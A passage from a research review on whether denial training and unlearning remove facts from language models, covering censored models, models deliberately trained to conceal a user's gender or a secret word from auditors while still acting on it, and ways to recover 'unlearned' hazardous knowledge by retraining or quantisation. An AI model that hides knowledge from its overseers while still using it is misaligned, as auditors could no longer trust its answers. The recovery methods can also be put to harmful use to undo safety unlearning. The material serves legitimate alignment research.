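The models could also recognise many of their own false answers. Casademunt and colleagues showed each model one of its earlier answers as if another model had written it, and asked whether it was factually correct. They left out ambiguous answers and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on true and false answers, for which guessing gives 50%. Qwen3-32B scored 86%, while GPT-4.1 mini scored 92% on the same answers. The smaller Qwen scored 83%, compared with 96% for GPT-4.1 mini. The smaller Qwen labelled 96% of its false answers as false, but also 29% of its true ones.

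The scores fell when the researchers instead asked each model, right after its answer, whether it had just said anything inaccurate. Qwen3-32B dropped to 75%. The smaller model dropped to 34%, which is worse than guessing, because it labeled its true answers inaccurate more often than its false ones. So a model may be worse at judging a statement presented as its own than one presented as someone else's. A test of denial training that asks the model about its own answers could therefore miss knowledge that is still there.

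Judging an answer is easier than producing one because the answer already contains the names and events. But a model that had lost the facts would have little to judge the answer by.

#### What the developers did

Outsiders don't know in detail how the developers trained these models. Casademunt and colleagues infer from the models' behaviour that the developers trained them to censor. The developers may have used example refusals, false answers, rewards for approved answers, selected pretraining text, or a combination of these. If some facts were rare in pretraining, some of the apparent censorship is ignorance. The study shows that a model can hold facts that it regularly denies or withholds, but it doesn't show which kind of training target produced this behaviour, or in what order the model learned the facts and the denials.

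The denied facts are also true, so they fit with much else the models learned about Chinese history. An isolated error such as 450°F fits with less of what a model has learned, so denials might suppress it more thoroughly.

### A model that uses what it denies knowing

Researchers studying the censored models had to infer from the results how the models had been trained. For *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) built a model in which they controlled both the knowledge and the denial. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 9B on 500 questions that users ask about themselves, with answers that all suit a woman in one version and a man in the other. When a user asks about daily iron intake, the assistant recommends 18 mg in the female version and 8 mg in the male one. No example states the user's gender outright, so the model has to infer it.

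In the same run, the researchers trained the model on 150 examples in which a user asks what their own gender is and the assistant declines to say. The model then began to confuse "my gender" with "your gender", so they added 75 examples in which the assistant explains that, as an AI, it has no gender. They also mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat, because narrow fine-tuning on a few hundred examples can leave unnaturally obvious traces in the activations.

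To measure whether the models used the user's gender, they wrote 400 questions with two possible answers, one right for a woman and one for a man. The original Gemma scored near chance. The fine-tuned models scored far higher, about as well as the original did when the question began with the user's gender. Some of the questions nearly ask for the gender itself, such as one about which sex chromosomes the user has, so the refusals apparently covered only a narrow range of phrasings.

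When the models were asked directly, a small auditor model that read only the question and the reply guessed the gender correctly 50% of the time, no better than chance. The auditor was right 87% of the time when it was given descriptions of what was active inside the model as it declined to answer, and more than 95% of the time with methods that worked only through the text.

This is the clearest demonstration that a model can deny a fact and still use it, but it provides little evidence of how often that happens, because the researchers trained the model to do both, with more than three times as many examples of use as of refusal. To test whether training on refusals removes the fact, researchers would first teach the model the gender, then train it only on refusals and measure whether its score on the 400 questions fell. Cywiński and colleagues had no reason to run that test because they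 wanted a model with a known secret to try out ways of finding secrets.

#### A suppressed word

Another of their models played a guessing game about a secret word, such as "gold". They trained it on 300 conversations in which it hints at the word and 150 examples in which it refuses to say it. The word never appears in the training data. The model learned to hint at the right word, but it was very hard to make it say the word. On direct questions, the best of their standard methods raised the auditor's success only from 1% to 7%.

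Cywiński and colleagues found that the fine-tuning had strongly suppressed the English word. Attempts to get the model to reveal the word were notably more successful when it could answer in another language. Evidently, the model could still use the concept to give hints. For a claim like 450°F, the equivalent would be a model that avoids the figure but tells the user to set the oven very hot.

### Correcting a claim and then going along with it

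Even without being trained to deny a claim, a model can deny it and still use it. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied what ordinary models do with a user's false claim in *Knowing but Not Correcting*. They collected 300 requests with a false premise, such as one to describe the features of Tesla's Model S at its 2008 launch (it launched in 2012). They sent each request alone and as part of a routine task, with a purpose, a format and a remark such as "without any extra explanations". An AI judge, given a description of the error, decided whether the model had corrected it.

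DeepSeek-V3.2 corrected the Tesla date when given only the request. When the same request was for a literature review in formal prose, again with nothing added, the model presented the car's 2008 debut as fact. The other models often did the same.

| Model | Corrected the claim when alone | Of those, went along with it in at least one task version | Stated it as fact in a separate test with all task elements combined |
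|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96% | 90% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 94% | 84% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80% | 83% | 58% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92% | 81% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 31% | 4% |

For the study's headline rates, in the third column, Chen and colleagues tried up to ten versions of the task for each claim and counted the claim if the model went along with it in any of them. These rates therefore measure how easily a model can fail, not how often it does. The last column is closer to an ordinary failure rate, although it leaves out answers that hedged.

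Instructions not to add anything had the largest effect of any single element tested. In one series with a 50-word limit, GPT-5.1 stated the false claim as fact in 10% of cases when the prompt didn't discourage comments, and in 90% when the user asked for a plain statement of fact without caveats. Some of this is the model following instructions, since the user asked for a text without corrections. The claim is still false, but the model's output is poor evidence of what it has learned.

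Chen and colleagues argue that the model detects the error either way. In 134 pairs of requests, Qwen3.5-9B assigned similar probabilities to the false words in both settings (the correlation was 0.96). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because those probabilities depend largely on the wording, which was the same in both settings. Their attempts to repair the behaviour provide a better argument. They raised the model's correction rate on these requests from 0% to 58% by adding a fixed vector to its activations, without retraining it, though its score on a set of reasoning questions fell from 78% to 61%.

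Nobody had trained these models to deny the claims, and the claims were in the prompts rather than in the weights, so the benchmark measures neither suppression nor removal of a learned fact. But it complicates tests of downstream use. Suppose a denial-trained model denies the 450°F figure when asked but writes it into an oven program on request. If the request mentions the figure, the model could just be following instructions. To rule this out, the experimenter has to leave the figure out of the task or run the same task on a model that never learned the claim.

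### When training on "that is wrong" changes belief

The studies of censored and secret-keeping models might suggest that training on answers only ever changes what a model says. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, provide evidence against so general a conclusion. They studied retraction, which here means that a model, without a prompt to do so, takes back an answer it has just given. (It has nothing to do with journals.)

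Yang and Jia asked models questions such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City". If a model answered "Hillary Clinton", they asked it in a separate conversation where she was born. They kept only the wrong answers that the model's own replies to such follow-up questions contradicted, then presented each wrong answer to the model as the start of its response and let it continue. Llama 3.1 8B retracted 26% of these answers, and two other models of similar size retracted 11% and 13%.

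To find out why the rate was so low, Yang and Jia fitted linear probes to the activations at the end of right and wrong answers to other sets of questions. The probes didn't separate right answers from wrong ones very well, but they predicted which answers the model would take back. Yang and Jia call what the probes measure the model's momentary belief, since it can conflict with what the model says when asked separately. When they shifted the activations towards "wrong", the models took back more than 70% of all answers, right or wrong, and when they shifted them towards "right", the models took back almost none.

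Yang and Jia then fine-tuned the models to continue right answers with "is the correct answer" and wrong ones with "is not the correct answer". Llama then took back 85% of its wrong answers, up from 26%, though it also took back more right ones. The original probes now separated right answers from wrong ones better, whereas their readings should have stayed much the same if the training had changed only the wording. Shifting the activations along the old direction also still controlled the behaviour, and a shift towards "right" cut the share of wrong answers taken back from 85% to 28%. Yang and Jia conclude that the fine-tuning changed the internal belief and not just a surface format.

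The probes came from other data and an unmodified model, yet the old direction still worked in the fine-tuned model, which suggests that the training reused an existing mechanism. However, the probe may partly detect which words are coming, because it reads the activations just before the fine-tuned model writes "is" or "is not".

This training differed in three ways from the kinds that left the facts in place. First, its labels were truthful, and the model had to affirm right answers as well as reject wrong ones. Right and wrong answers were given to the same sort of question, so neither a general habit of saying "not" nor a habit tied to a topic would have worked. As in the last row of the toy table, the response had to depend on the individual fact. By contrast, the training on gender always called for a refusal, so a habit of declining that question was enough to achieve a low loss.

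The model also already had the knowledge it needed. It could give Hillary Clinton's birthplace, and the training taught it to apply that knowledge to an answer it had just given. A model trained to deny 450°F may have no similar knowledge to use, unless it still has the older figure of 350°F. Without that figure, truthful labels on other claims would help only if the model could infer from them that 450°F is false.

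The last difference is that Yang and Jia measured momentary belief, a reading taken during one answer to one kind of question, and they trained and tested on the same kinds of question. Their test also starts after the model has given the wrong answer, so it can't show whether the model would give that answer less often or stop relying on the error in a task where nobody had stated it.

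## Unlearning methods and what they leave behind

Most unlearning methods use a forget set, which contains examples of text the model should lose, and a retain set, which contains examples of text it should keep. These methods usually target the wording of a fact, or the activations that wording produces, whereas denial training teaches a new answer to a question about the fact. Unlearning therefore ought to have a better chance of removing the fact.

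### The four main losses

Gradient ascent is ordinary training in reverse. Fine-tuning lowers −log p(answer | question), while gradient ascent lowers

loss = log p(answer | question)

averaged over the forget set, so each step makes the answer less likely. To see how hard it pushes, suppose the model gives every possible answer i a score z_i and turns the scores into probabilities with p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ e^(z_j). Each step lowers the score of the unwanted answer in proportion to 1 − p. The push therefore gets stronger as the answer gets rarer, and the loss has no minimum at which training would settle. It doesn't specify what the model should say instead, and it protects nothing else the model knows.

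Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, applied gradient ascent to a small Llama model that had learned facts about invented authors from TOFU, a standard test set for unlearning. When they asked about the professions of one author's parents, the model answered by repeating the word "always". This reply received perfect automatic scores for forgetting because it had nothing in common with the old answer.

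The usual remedy is to add a retain term, which gives a method called gradient difference:

loss = log p(forget answer) − λ · log p(retain answer)

The second term is ordinary training on the retain set, weighted by λ. It protects what the retain set covers, but the ascent term tends to dominate the updates, and general performance can still decline.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) weakens the push as it succeeds. Let r be the answer's current probability divided by its probability in the original model. The loss is

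loss = (2/β) · log(1 + r^β)

where β controls how quickly the push fades. Differentiating this gives the gradient ascent step multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). With β = 1, that factor is 1 at the start, 0.18 once the answer is a tenth as likely as it was, and 0.02 at a hundredth. Training then mostly leaves the answer alone, which makes a collapse into one repeated word less likely. NPO still doesn't specify a replacement, and experimenters often add a retain term here too.

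Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) ignores the answers and works on the activations in a few layers:

loss = ‖h(x_f) − c·u‖² + α · ‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

Here h(x_f) and h(x_r) are the model's activations on forget and retain text, h₀ gives the original model's activations, u is a fixed random direction, and c scales it. The first term pushes activations on forget text towards a meaningless point, which leaves later layers little usable information but doesn't train the model to give any particular answer in place of the old one. The second term keeps activations on retain text near their original values.

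Training on incorrect facts does supply a replacement. For a simple version, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, took multiple-choice questions, wrote a statement for each wrong option and fine-tuned the model on all of them. Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975, and the wrong options were 1971, 1973 and 1978. The loss is

loss = −Σ log p(wrong answer k) + α · (ordinary loss on the retain set)

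If the model fits the three wrong statements perfectly, it gives each wrong year a third of the probability and the right year none. A model that had never learned the year would still give the right one some probability, so anyone who knew the procedure could look for the plausible year that gets no probability.

Wang, Griffin and colleagues, whose false recipes for ricin and methamphetamine came up earlier, trained models on synthetic documents that gave one consistent false account instead of several conflicting ones. The models then almost always gave the false version, even under jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). This is good evidence that the false account takes priority over the true one. It is weaker evidence that the true account is gone, because jailbreaks overcome refusals to answer and don't favour one account over the other. It also doesn't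 show whether further training can bring the true account back.

### Where the lost probability goes

Probabilities have to add up to 1, so when one answer becomes less likely, others become more likely. Gradient ascent doesn't share out the difference evenly. In the score model above, a step changes the scores by

unwanted answer: −η · (1 − p)

any other answer j: +η · p_j

where η is the step size. The answers that were already likely gain most, and the likeliest alternative to a sentence is often the same thing in other words.

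The table illustrates the effect with made-up numbers. In this example, a model has learned that cakes bake at 450°F, and the forget set contains one sentence with that claim. The third column shows what would happen if the probabilities of the other answers grew in proportion.

| Answer | Before | Target at 1%, the rest scaled up equally | Target at 1% after gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bake it at 450°F." (the target) | 80% | 1% | 1% |
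| "Set the oven to 450." | 15% | 74% | 97% |
| "Bake it at 350°F." | 4% | 20% | 2% |
| "I'm not sure." | 1% | 5% | 0.4% |

Before training, 95% of the model's answers gave the false temperature. After training, 98% did, even though the model had become very unlikely to produce the sentence in the forget set. Negative preference optimization (NPO) would change the model in the same way but more slowly, because it only makes the training updates smaller.

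The example gives each answer a separate score, which leaves out an important effect. In a real network, a sentence and its paraphrase share most of their weights, so lowering the score of one tends to lower the other's too. Finding out which effect is larger requires measurement.

Li and colleagues call the shift towards likely alternatives the squeezing effect and measured it on the TOFU benchmark. They collected many answers from the original model, grouped them by likelihood, and tracked each group during unlearning. Under both gradient ascent and NPO, the most likely alternatives at first became more likely still. They remained more likely under NPO, but fell under gradient ascent when the whole model later broke down. An AI judge rated the NPO model's answers as closer in meaning to the original answers than those of a model trained without the forget set, which is the relevant baseline.

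One example is an author who "typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience". NPO lowered the probability of that answer from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model still said "She mainly writes in English." This alone is poor evidence that the model retained the fact, since a model with no information about her might well guess English.

The proposed remedy is to also unlearn the model's own most confident answers, either token by token or as whole sampled answers. On TOFU, the gains over NPO were modest. The benefit was clearer on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. The whole-answer version lowered the score of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 64% to 26% on the biology questions, about the level of guessing, while its score on the general MMLU exam fell from 58% to 54%. NPO reached 27% on biology but lowered MMLU to 44%. RMU did about as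 well as the new method, with 29% on biology and 55% on MMLU.

### Retraining on some of the facts

A score at the level of guessing could still mean that the model holds the answers and doesn't give them. Deeb and Roger set out to separate the two cases. Their standard for removal is formal: if Y is the answer to a question, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning procedure, then

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

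where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Had the World Health Organization been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, the weights after unlearning should look no different. Nobody can compute this for a real model, so they estimated it with the retraining test described in the first section.

"Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?" applied gradient difference, RMU and the incorrect-answer method mainly to Llama 3 8B, using plain statements of the facts. It split the facts into five groups of 157, fine-tuned the unlearned model on four of them in multiple-choice form, and tested the model on the fifth. Three of the datasets covered facts learned in pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, academic subjects from MMLU, and WMDP questions with overlapping ones removed. The facts were nearly independent, so learning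 four groups should reveal little about the fifth.

Their measure was

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

on the held-out group. For all three methods and all three pretrained datasets, it was at least 88%. Guessing inflates this figure somewhat. If the original model scored 70% on four-option questions, a model with no knowledge at all would still have a recovery rate of 36%, and a rate of 88% would mean that about four fifths of the knowledge above guessing had come back. That is still most of it.

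Those results came from models that had lost at most 5% of their accuracy on the retain set. On the dataset of years, accuracy after retraining stayed high even when Deeb and Roger ran RMU so strongly that retain accuracy fell to 25%, so the protection of other knowledge does not seem to explain the result there. Retraining also recovered most of the lost accuracy in a Zephyr model released by RMU's creators, which shows that RMU's low score on WMDP, at least, was mostly due to suppression.

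These experiments are from 2024 and used a model that is now old and small. The test could also miss facts if a method had hidden each one in a different part of the network.

### The birthdays that did not come back

The fourth dataset paired random names with random years of birth. These facts were certainly independent, but Deeb and Roger first had to teach them to the model by fine-tuning. In an early version of the paper, retraining recovered them as it did the facts in the other datasets. Then a conference reviewer asked about duplicate names, and Deeb and Roger found that some names appeared more than once with different years. After they replaced the duplicates, the recovery rate was still high for RMU but below 35% for gradient difference and the incorrect-answer method.

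With four options, that is close to the 25% expected from guessing. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% after the same retraining. By this test, two fairly crude methods had removed the facts.

Another experiment suggests that the test can detect birthdays that remain in a model after unlearning. The researchers taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then ran gradient difference on only the second half. The facts had to still be there, since the unlearning didn't change the layers that held them. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%.

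It isn't clear why these facts were easier to remove. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easy to reverse. Another possibility is that a random birthday has no connection to anything else the model knows, so a method can delete it without disturbing related knowledge or being undone by it. The dataset of years counts somewhat against this, because exact years are also fairly isolated facts, yet they came back after unlearning. The finding also comes from a single fine-tuned dataset.

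The exception is a problem for research on implanted facts. If an experimenter implants the figure 450°F, trains the model to deny it, and finds by every test that it is gone, the same kind of training might still do nothing to an error from pretraining, which is the kind people mostly want to correct. A failure is more informative, because if denials can't remove a claim the model recently learned in fine-tuning, they are unlikely to remove one that appeared in thousands of its training documents.

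It is hard to say how far this applies to synthetic document fine-tuning. Synthetic documents implant a claim with much more supporting detail than a random birthday, which is only a name paired with a year. Slocum and colleagues found in their tests that this often implants the claim quite deeply. Such claims may be harder to remove than the birthdays and easier to remove than pretrained facts, but this is a guess.

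### Getting the fact back without teaching anything

More recent work has found easier ways to bring back facts learned in pretraining. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran six unlearning methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B and 32B, using facts from Wikidata, a public database, and the Harry Potter books.

Their most telling result involves quantisation, which rounds a model's weights so that it needs less memory. Suppose unlearning changes a weight from 0.5312 to 0.5298. Rounding to two decimals makes both 0.53, which erases the change. Methods that try to spare other knowledge make many such small changes. After gradient ascent or NPO, quantisation brought back between 78% and 89% of the forgotten answers, depending on the model and the type of question. Rounding adds no information about anybody's citizenship, so the answers must still have been in the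 weights. People often round weights to run a model on a smaller computer, and could undo the unlearning by accident.

A method called PALU trains the model to be as uncertain as possible at the start of an answer. It resisted recovery much better on the Llama model, where quantisation recovered only 4% of the answers to direct questions. But on the Wikidata facts it also halved the model's score on a set of reasoning tasks. RMU kept 99% of that score but removed little. No method achieved thorough forgetting and resistance to recovery while leaving reasoning intact.

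Qian and colleagues also tested whether a model could still use a forgotten fact as a step in reasoning. They combined facts using six patterns from logic and had GPT-4o write questions that depend on the forgotten fact without stating it. If Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, and France is in Europe, a question that chains the two facts would be "In which continent did Louis Joseph hold citizenship?" In an elimination question, the model has to narrow several candidates down to one, and in a backward question, it has to reason back from a consequence that turned out false.

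They score forgetting as 1 minus the ratio of accuracy after unlearning to accuracy before. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percent. (A task vector is the change in weights that fine-tuning on the facts would cause, which the method subtracts.)

| Method | Direct question | Chain | Elimination | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72 | 83 | 33 | 89 |
| NPO | 72 | 61 | 31 | 27 |
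| Task vector | 59 | 64 | 35 | 28 |
| RMU | 22 | 33 | 81 | 11 |

NPO appeared to remove nearly three quarters of the facts when the model was tested with direct questions, but barely a quarter when it was tested with backward questions. The model seems able to use facts it no longer states. This result deserves less weight than the quantisation result, though, because the score compares the model with itself before unlearning, not with a model that never knew the facts. If guessing gets a third of the elimination questions right and the original model got 90% right, complete removal would score only 63%.

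### Cutting the supporting facts

A model can also reconstruct a lost fact from related facts. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that no longer recalls that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings but may still recall that Arthur is the father of both. Wang and colleagues unlearn enough of the supporting facts to break every such chain of inference. To find the chains, they prompt the model about related people and decode from its activations names that its answers left out. They then use a language model to check whether each chain supports the target fact.

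The method unlearns a minimum cut, which is the set of facts in which the model has the lowest total confidence, provided the set includes at least one fact from every path. Suppose the model assigns 95% confidence to Arthur being Ron's father and 80% to his being Ginny's, and 90% to Molly being Ron's mother and 70% to her being Ginny's. The two facts about Ginny's parents total 1.5, while all four facts total 3.35. Unlearning those two removes the model's knowledge of who Ginny's parents are.

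Wang, Niu and colleagues tried this with gradient ascent on the 100 Harry Potter facts with the most supporting paths. They counted a path as broken if the model got any fact on it wrong. Otherwise, they scored the path by how far the model's confidence in its weakest fact had dropped.

| Model | What was unlearned | Paths broken | Nearby answers unchanged | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | target facts only | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
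| | targets and all supporting facts | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| | targets and the minimum cut | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 4 31B | target facts only | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| | targets and all supporting facts | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | targets and the minimum cut | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.70 |

Gemma's perfect score of 1.00 reflects general damage, since the model could no longer reason at all. The minimum cut avoids this damage but leaves more paths open. The score covers only the supporting facts, not whether the model can still produce the target fact. It also relies on direct multiple-choice questions, so a supporting fact that the model still holds but no longer states would count as cut. The quantisation results give good reason to suspect that this happened with many of them. The method also worked less well with more target facts. On Qwen, the average score across five unlearning methods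 fell from 0.99 with 50 target facts to 0.73 with 200.

A model could work out that two people are siblings from facts about their parents, even if it was never trained on a sentence about the siblings, so this kind of inference does not quite show that removal failed. But if the aim is to keep the relation secret, the supporting facts have to be removed too. For a false claim, the supporting claims would mostly be false as well. An isolated error may have few of them, but synthetic documents that implant 450°F also implant supporting details about technique, and a model could infer the temperature from those.

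### Removing a scientific claim

Language models can learn false claims from retracted papers in their pretraining data. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took 438 claims from 245 papers in Dolma, a public collection of training text. Of these papers, 91 had since been retracted, and the rest were in computer science and medicine. GPT-5 extracted the claims and wrote questions about each in several formats, such as multiple choice and true or false. The researchers split the questions into two sets about the same claims, used one set for unlearning, and tested the model on both. If unlearning removes the claims themselves, the model should do badly on both sets.

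The table shows the share of exactly correct answers for the retracted papers. NPO here includes a retain term.

| Model and method | Questions used in unlearning | Other questions on the same claims | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, gradient difference, first set | 88% → 45% | 85% → 78% | 59% → 59% |
| OLMo 3 7B, gradient difference, second set | 85% → 44% | 88% → 55% | 59% → 56% |
| Llama 3 8B, gradient difference, first set | 85% → 68% | 76% → 75% | 65% → 65% |
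| Llama 3 8B, NPO, first set | 85% → 33% | 76% → 13% | 65% → 51% |
| Llama 3 8B, NPO, second set | 76% → 2% | 85% → 44% | 65% → 56% |

Paul and colleagues conclude that forgetting is mostly limited to the questions used in unlearning. That fits the first and third rows and most of their computer science results, where OLMo fell from 94% to 58% on the questions used in unlearning but only from 89% to 88% on the other set. The second row fits less well, and the two NPO rows don't fit. The NPO models failed on both sets, but they also lost 8 to 14 points on MMLU. A model that had only lost the claims would still guess many true-or-false questions correctly, so a score of 2% suggests that the model avoids the right answers or no longer gives usable ones.

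Another difficulty is that a model may be able to answer some of the questions without having read the paper. For example, some general knowledge of machine learning could be enough to work out the claim that training a multilingual model on English job titles improves its results in English and worsens them in other languages. So when unlearning one set of questions doesn't affect the other, the claim may have survived, or the model may have worked out the answers without it. A retraining test requires facts that nobody could guess, and scientific claims are rarely like that.

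### When suppression is enough

Removing a fact is sometimes unnecessary. If a model recites a private person's address, the harm comes from reciting it, so reliably preventing that solves most of the problem. In such cases, a well-trained refusal might work as well as removal. Deeb and Roger describe removal as a stronger property than safety may strictly require. In their comparison of ways to test unlearning, they match ordinary use, where nobody is trying to extract the information, with simply prompting the model and counting how often the information appears. Suppression also tends to use fewer resources and do less damage than removal, as the results for RMU and for the supporting facts suggest.

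How well suppression holds up depends on who has access to the model and what kind of access they have. If the developer publishes the weights, a user can fine-tune them or round them to lower precision, and much of what the model seemed to have lost comes back. If the developer keeps the weights private, users can only prompt the model. Suppression could in principle withstand every prompt, but nobody can try every jailbreak, and testers have tended to overestimate a model's robustness because it resisted the attacks they knew.

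The case for suppression is weaker when the claim is false, because the harm usually comes from using the claim rather than repeating it. A model that never mentions 450°F but still writes oven programs that use it has kept the harmful behavior. Suppressing the false figure can also make the true one less likely. In the baking example above, gradient ascent more than halved the probability of the correct answer.

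## Training on the true fact in place of the false one

A replacement correction gives the model a true answer to learn, whereas gradient ascent only makes a false one less likely. The model in the earlier example gave the false baking temperature in 95% of its answers, 80% as "Bake it at 450°F." and 15% as "Set the oven to 450." If an experimenter fine-tunes it on "Bake it at 350°F.", each step raises the score of that answer by η · (1 − p) and lowers the score of every other answer j by η · p_j, so the most likely false answers lose the most. By the time the true answer reaches 90%, the first false wording has dropped to about 6% and the second to about 4%. Gradient ascent on the first wording had raised the second to 97%.

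The two-city toy gives a similar comparison between denying the false fact and training on the true one. If the model already gives Berlin as the capital of France (s = +4), training on "It is false that the capital of France is Berlin" pushes s further up with a force of about 0.02, while training on "The capital of France is Paris" pushes it down with a force of 0.98.

In both calculations, the true and false answers are alternatives for the same blank. The model isn't filling in that blank when it writes an oven program, so the training makes 450 less likely there only if the model relies on the same weights to write the program as it does to answer the question. Training on the true fact could therefore correct the model's answer while the model continues to use the false fact in programs.

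Any new answer might also help, whether true or not. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) describes a test of this within single answers, without training. The experimenters replaced a model's initial error with the correct fact and let the model continue. The share of answers with a further error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. But inserting a different wrong fact worked about as well. It left 61% of answers free of later errors, compared with 55% for the correct fact, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. So the benefit may have come mostly from removing the original error. A study of replacement training would need a similar control, in which some models learn Madrid in place of Berlin.

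### A guessing game about capitals

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, built a test that separates a model's answer about a fact from a decision based on it. The test uses a board of eight cards, each naming a city. One card names the true capital of a country, one names the false capital they trained into the model, and six name other capitals. Without seeing the board, the model answers seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the country's capital is among four named cities. A fixed program, the decoder, then uses the answers to pick a card. Since the decoder never changes, a different pick on the same board can only come from different answers.

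Each card has its own pattern of seven correct answers. For example, two of the patterns might be:

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the capital is Paris | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| If the capital is Berlin | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |

Any two patterns differ in exactly four places, so four questions separate Paris from Berlin, and the other three have the same right answer for both cities. The decoder picks the card whose pattern is closest to the model's answers, which means one wrong answer never changes the pick. For the decoder to pick Berlin over Paris, the model has to answer at least three of the four separating questions as though Berlin were the capital, or two if a tie-break favors Berlin.

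Models often have a general leaning towards "true" or "false". To cancel it, Tian and Rizoiu ask about each group of four cards, S, and also about the four remaining cards, S′, and compute

p(yes) = σ(½ · [ℓ(S) − ℓ(S′)])

where ℓ is the log-probability of "true" minus that of "false". They count the answer as yes if p is at least ½.

They fine-tuned eight models on plain statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 false statements for each chosen country. For comparison, they trained a second copy of each model on the same text with the true capital in those statements. Neither copy was trained on the game. The table gives results for five of the models.

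| Model | Prefers the false capital on direct questions, after false training | Picks the false capital in the game, truthful → false training | Picks the true capital in the game, truthful → false training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 100% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 100% | 1.6% → 5.6% | 88.7% → 85.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
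| Qwen3.5 9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |

The models preferred the falsehood when asked about it but mostly acted on the truth, which is the reverse of the gap that denial produces. This suggests that the false training was shallow. It repeated a few sentence templates, and Slocum and colleagues had found that a model trained on paraphrases of a single text can state a claim but makes less use of it. For the two smallest models, the training text also kept 465 true statements per country, but these don't explain much, because removing them in two further runs still produced only a small shift towards the false capital.

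Some tasks also let a model avoid the false fact. Tian and Rizoiu asked 1.5B models trained on false facts for the currency used in a country's capital. One model answered "Chilean peso" for Chile, but when the prompt told it to name the capital first, it wrote "Berlin", the false capital, and then "Euro". Over 231 such questions, the models' answers fitted the false city 63 times when they named the capital first and once when they answered straight away. Only four of these prompts passed all the researchers' checks that the model knew the facts involved, so the result illustrates how a falsehood can enter a chain of reasoning but doesn't measure how often it does.

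A right answer didn't guarantee a right decision either. With 500 false statements per country instead of 1,000, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the model's pick switched from the true capital to the false one. The true capital's lead had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15 in log-probability per token. A test that records only which answer scores higher would miss this drop.

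### Correcting the capitals

Tian and Rizoiu then tried two ways to undo the false training. The first was replay, which here means further training on text that leaves out the affected countries. The second was a replacement correction, which means training on the true statements.

Replay did not reduce false answers in one study, where the models began their answer with the false city on 121 of 165 prompts before replay and on 146 after it. Training on the true capitals worked far better on direct questions. The correction also lasted in single runs with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Neither model gave a false capital on 48 factual prompts, even after training on another 512,000 tokens of unrelated text.

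The game gave a very different result in their main correction study. They used Qwen2.5 1.5B and three sets of eleven countries, with one run for each set. They rotated the capitals within each set, so that every false capital was another country's true one, and replaced all the true statements about those countries with false ones. They trained the models for 2,048 updates on the false text, then for another 2,048 on the true version.

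The corrected models preferred the true capital in 96.4 to 100% of direct comparisons. In the game, they picked it on 10.8% of boards, slightly below the 12.5% expected by chance. Models that were first trained truthfully and then given the same correction picked it on 88.4%.

Before the correction, the falsely trained models picked the true capital on 81.1 to 93.5% of the game's boards, even though their training text contained no true statement about those countries. The correction restored the factual answer but made their decisions in the game worse. Tian and Rizoiu conclude that correction doesn't restore the decisions built on the answer, but most of those decisions were already right before it.

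#### The comparison with replay

Any further training might harm a model's ability to play. To separate that effect from the effect of the true statements, the researchers computed

contrast = (F_correction − F_replay) − (T_correction − T_replay)

where F is the game accuracy of a model that began with false training, and T that of one that began with truthful training. Suppose the falsely trained model scores 11% after correction and 80% after replay, while the truthfully trained one scores 88% and 90%. The contrast is −69 − (−2) = −67 points. A negative value means that the correction, compared with replay, cost the falsely trained model more than it cost the other.

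Those scores are made up. The actual contrasts in the three runs were −67.3, −27.3 and −72.4 points. The second is smaller because replay also did harm in that run. The corrected model still played badly, since no corrected model scored above 17.1%. Given the ranges that Tian and Rizoiu report for the other scores, the falsely trained model in that run can't have scored above about 62% after replay, although it had scored at least 81% before. So the false training left at least one model fragile enough that unrelated text also damaged its play.

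#### Continued use or damage

If the corrected models had still been using the falsehood, they should have picked the false capital. They did so on only 25 of 825 boards, compared with about 103 expected from random picking. On 696 boards, the model preferred the true capital in all five wordings of the direct question, but the decoder still ended on a wrong card.

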